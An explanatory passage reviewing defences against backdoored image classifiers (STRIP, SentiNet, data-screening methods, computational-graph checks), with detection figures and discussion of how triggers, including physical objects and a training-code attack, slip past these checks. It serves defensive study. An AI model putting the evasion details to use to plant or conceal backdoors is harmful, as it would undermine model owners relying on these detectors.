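The owner of a deployed model can test each new picture without examining the training data. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the reliability of a good trigger to detect it. The method blends the new picture with, for example, 100 clean ones and runs the model on every blend. If a clean picture of a goose is blended in turn with a lorry, a teapot and a dog, the model should give varied and uncertain answers. If the goose picture contains a trigger that overrides everything else, the model should still classify each blend as "hen".

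With *yₙᵢ* for the probability that the model gives to class *i* on blend *n*, the score is

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *yₙᵢ* log₂ *yₙᵢ*

*H* is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one class for every blend, and 1 if it always splits the probability equally between two classes. The owner measures *H* on clean pictures, picks a threshold that flags, for example, 1% of them, and treats any new picture with *H* below the threshold as suspicious.

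The formula measures how widely the model spreads its probability across classes for each blend, which is slightly different from how much its answers vary between blends. A model that labelled one blend a lorry and the next a teapot, each with high probability, would also get a low *H*. In practice, the models mostly spread their probability widely on clean blends, and the method worked very well. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, it caught all 2,000 triggered pictures in each test at a false alarm rate of 1%. With a nine-pixel square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of triggered pictures at the same false alarm rate, although the paper's summary gives less than 1% overall. The check is also fairly quick. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs and took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the original classification.

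If STRIP weights both images equally when it blends them, a single white pixel on a black background loses half its contrast. Whether STRIP detects the trigger then depends on whether the network still predicts "hen" at half contrast. Gao and colleagues found that STRIP detected triggers that were up to 90% transparent, but those networks had been trained on faint triggers, so the result doesn't show how a network trained on a fully white pixel would respond.

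STRIP can also miss a trigger that works only on some classes, because blending may remove the evidence of the source class. Gao and colleagues trained a trigger to work on seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The scores of clean and triggered pictures still differed, but the researchers concluded that an owner without triggered examples couldn't rely on STRIP.

### Cutting out the suspicious region

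Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, look for the part of a picture that produced the label and test it elsewhere. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap of the regions that raise the score of the predicted class, much like the class activation maps used to study the earrings.
2. Compute heatmaps for other classes that seem to be present, and subtract them, so that the real subject drops out.
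3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean pictures and count how many take on the same label.
4. Repeat with the region's contents replaced by noise, to see whether it changes labels merely by covering things up.

A region is suspicious if adding it to other images changes most of their labels, while adding noise in its place leaves the model confident. The model's owner sets the boundary using only clean images, so the method needs no example of an attack.

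| Attack | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN square on faces | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Flower patch on stop signs (BadNets) | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Toaster patch on ImageNet pictures | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Printed toaster patch beside a banana, on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result on stop signs to a coarse heatmap, which had 12 by 12 cells instead of 16 by 16 and mixed the flower with its surroundings. The ResNet18 that learned the "hen" pixel has an even coarser final grid of 7 by 7.

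SentiNet may still catch a single-pixel trigger. If the heatmap highlights one or two cells, the owner cuts out a small square of background containing the pixel and pastes it in the same place on another picture, which transfers the trigger. The method would fail if the pixel's signal had spread over most of the grid, because the cut-out would then cover most of the other picture and look like an ordinary large object. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the heatmap pointed to the trigger in an ImageNet model with their nine-pixel backdoor. They also showed that an attacker who controls the training loss can train a backdoored model to evade SentiNet.

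The printed toaster patch is encouraging for physical triggers, because SentiNet doesn't depend on whether an object exploits a backdoor or an existing weakness in the model. A toy robot cut out of a zoo photograph and pasted onto other pictures should make the model classify many of them as hens. But shortcut objects such as tennis balls can also determine a label on their own, so clean pictures of them could cause false alarms. Sunglasses would again be difficult, because they have to be pasted over the eyes of each new face.

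### Six objects on ten faces

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* tested three of these methods and Neural Cleanse, but not SentiNet, on its face recognition networks. The table shows what share of the pictures containing the trigger each method caught, averaged over ten target people at a poisoning rate of 25%.

| Object | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
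|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Spectral signatures caught two fifths of the poisoned pictures, but when the researchers removed the flagged pictures and retrained the model, attack success fell by less than 2%. About 80 poisoned pictures would have remained, roughly as many as the researchers had found sufficient to plant a backdoor. Clustering had a false alarm rate of 58% to 74%. If that is the share of clean pictures it flagged, it flagged a larger share of the clean pictures than of the poisoned ones.

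The researchers attribute this to features that real objects share with clean pictures. The faces used to train a network include some with glasses and scarves, so a bandana activates some of the same units as ordinary clothing, whereas a block of odd pixels activates separate units. As evidence, they report correlations of 0.33 to 0.74 between the network's responses to clean and triggered pictures in the last fully connected layer.

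These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. According to the caption, they all come from a network whose backdoor responds to sunglasses. The sunglasses have the lowest correlation, 0.33, so the one object that acted as a trigger in that network changed its responses the most. The researchers also give no correlation for a digital trigger for comparison.

The amount of poison offers a simpler explanation for the two data-screening methods' results. At a poisoning rate of 25%, the training set held about 143 poisoned photographs, all labelled as one person who had only about 43 clean ones. About 77% of the target class was therefore poisoned, but both methods rely on poisoned images being a minority. In the 2026 test on CIFAR-10, both already failed at 50%. The spectral results also barely differ between a bandana and a few dots, which would be odd if shared features were the main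 cause. A test with the same objects and 10% of the target class poisoned would distinguish between the two explanations.

STRIP doesn't look at the training data, so the amount of poison can't have affected it in this way. The researchers point out that objects fade when STRIP lays another picture over them, while high-contrast pixel patterns stay visible. The thin tattoo outline had the lowest detection rate, 11%, which fits this explanation. That is above chance, since the threshold allowed 5% false alarms, but an attacker wearing the tattoo would still get past the check almost nine times in ten.

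The researchers ran the defences only on faces, not on their nine object classes, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to ImageNet. Blending should still fade the trigger, since it affects a mug in the same way as a tattoo. Shared features could matter more for objects such as tennis balls and sunglasses, which an ImageNet network already has features for, and should matter less for an unfamiliar toy that appears with hundreds of unrelated classes in images labelled "hen".

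SentiNet detected a printed patch on video in 2018, and *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes a detector designed for plausible objects, such as a tennis ball pasted beside a chihuahua. The demonstration of that second detector compared only one backdoored network with one clean one. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, the accessory-search paper discussed earlier, overlooked this relevant work when it stated in 2025 that its researchers knew of no earlier detection method for physically realizable triggers.

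### When the training code makes the trigger

Activation clustering and spectral signatures can only find poisoned pictures that are in the dataset. The blind attack adds none to it, so the stored "hen" class has no second group to find, however well the network has learned the single-pixel trigger. Owners who collected the pictures themselves would also see little reason to screen them.

Methods that limit the influence of unusual pictures have a similar weakness. One of them, gradient shaping, caps how far the gradient can move the weights and adds random noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found settings that stopped an attack with 1% poisoned data but lowered accuracy on ImageNet to only 66%. Under the same settings, the code attack still succeeded 99% of the time because it put the backdoor into every batch, so the backdoor was no longer unusual.

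STRIP and SentiNet remain usable because they examine the pictures that reach the finished model. The owner can also check the training itself. When a network processes a batch, the software records each operation, from the first convolution to the final loss, in a computational graph, which it needs to calculate the gradients. The compromised loss runs the network a second time on the triggered copies, which adds an extra branch to the graph.

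Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose comparing this graph with a trusted copy. An expert builds, checks and signs the graph for the honest code, and the developers publish it with the model's code. During training, a program compares the actual graph with the signed one at every step, because the attack can work even if it runs in only some batches. Counting the loss functions isn't enough, because malicious code can calculate a loss without calling one. They used a prototype to show how the graph of a normal ResNet18 differs from that of one under the single-pixel attack.

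The check assumes that the attacker can change only the code that computes the loss, with no access to the optimiser or the training settings, and can't tamper with the signed graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that code could evade the check by updating the model without changing the graph, though they knew of no efficient way to do this while keeping the model accurate.

Both assumptions are hard to meet. An attacker who can change the loss code may be able to change other files too. Every legitimate change to the network or its loss also requires a new graph, which an expert has to inspect before signing. The extra time and memory from the second run would be easier to check, but both vary so much with hardware and batch size that the owner would need a reliable baseline for the same set-up.

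The graph also records operations, not the content of the images. A dataset with mislabelled geese goes through the same operations as a clean one, so the check cannot detect ordinary data poisoning. It cannot help someone who downloads a finished model either, because the comparison has to run during training.
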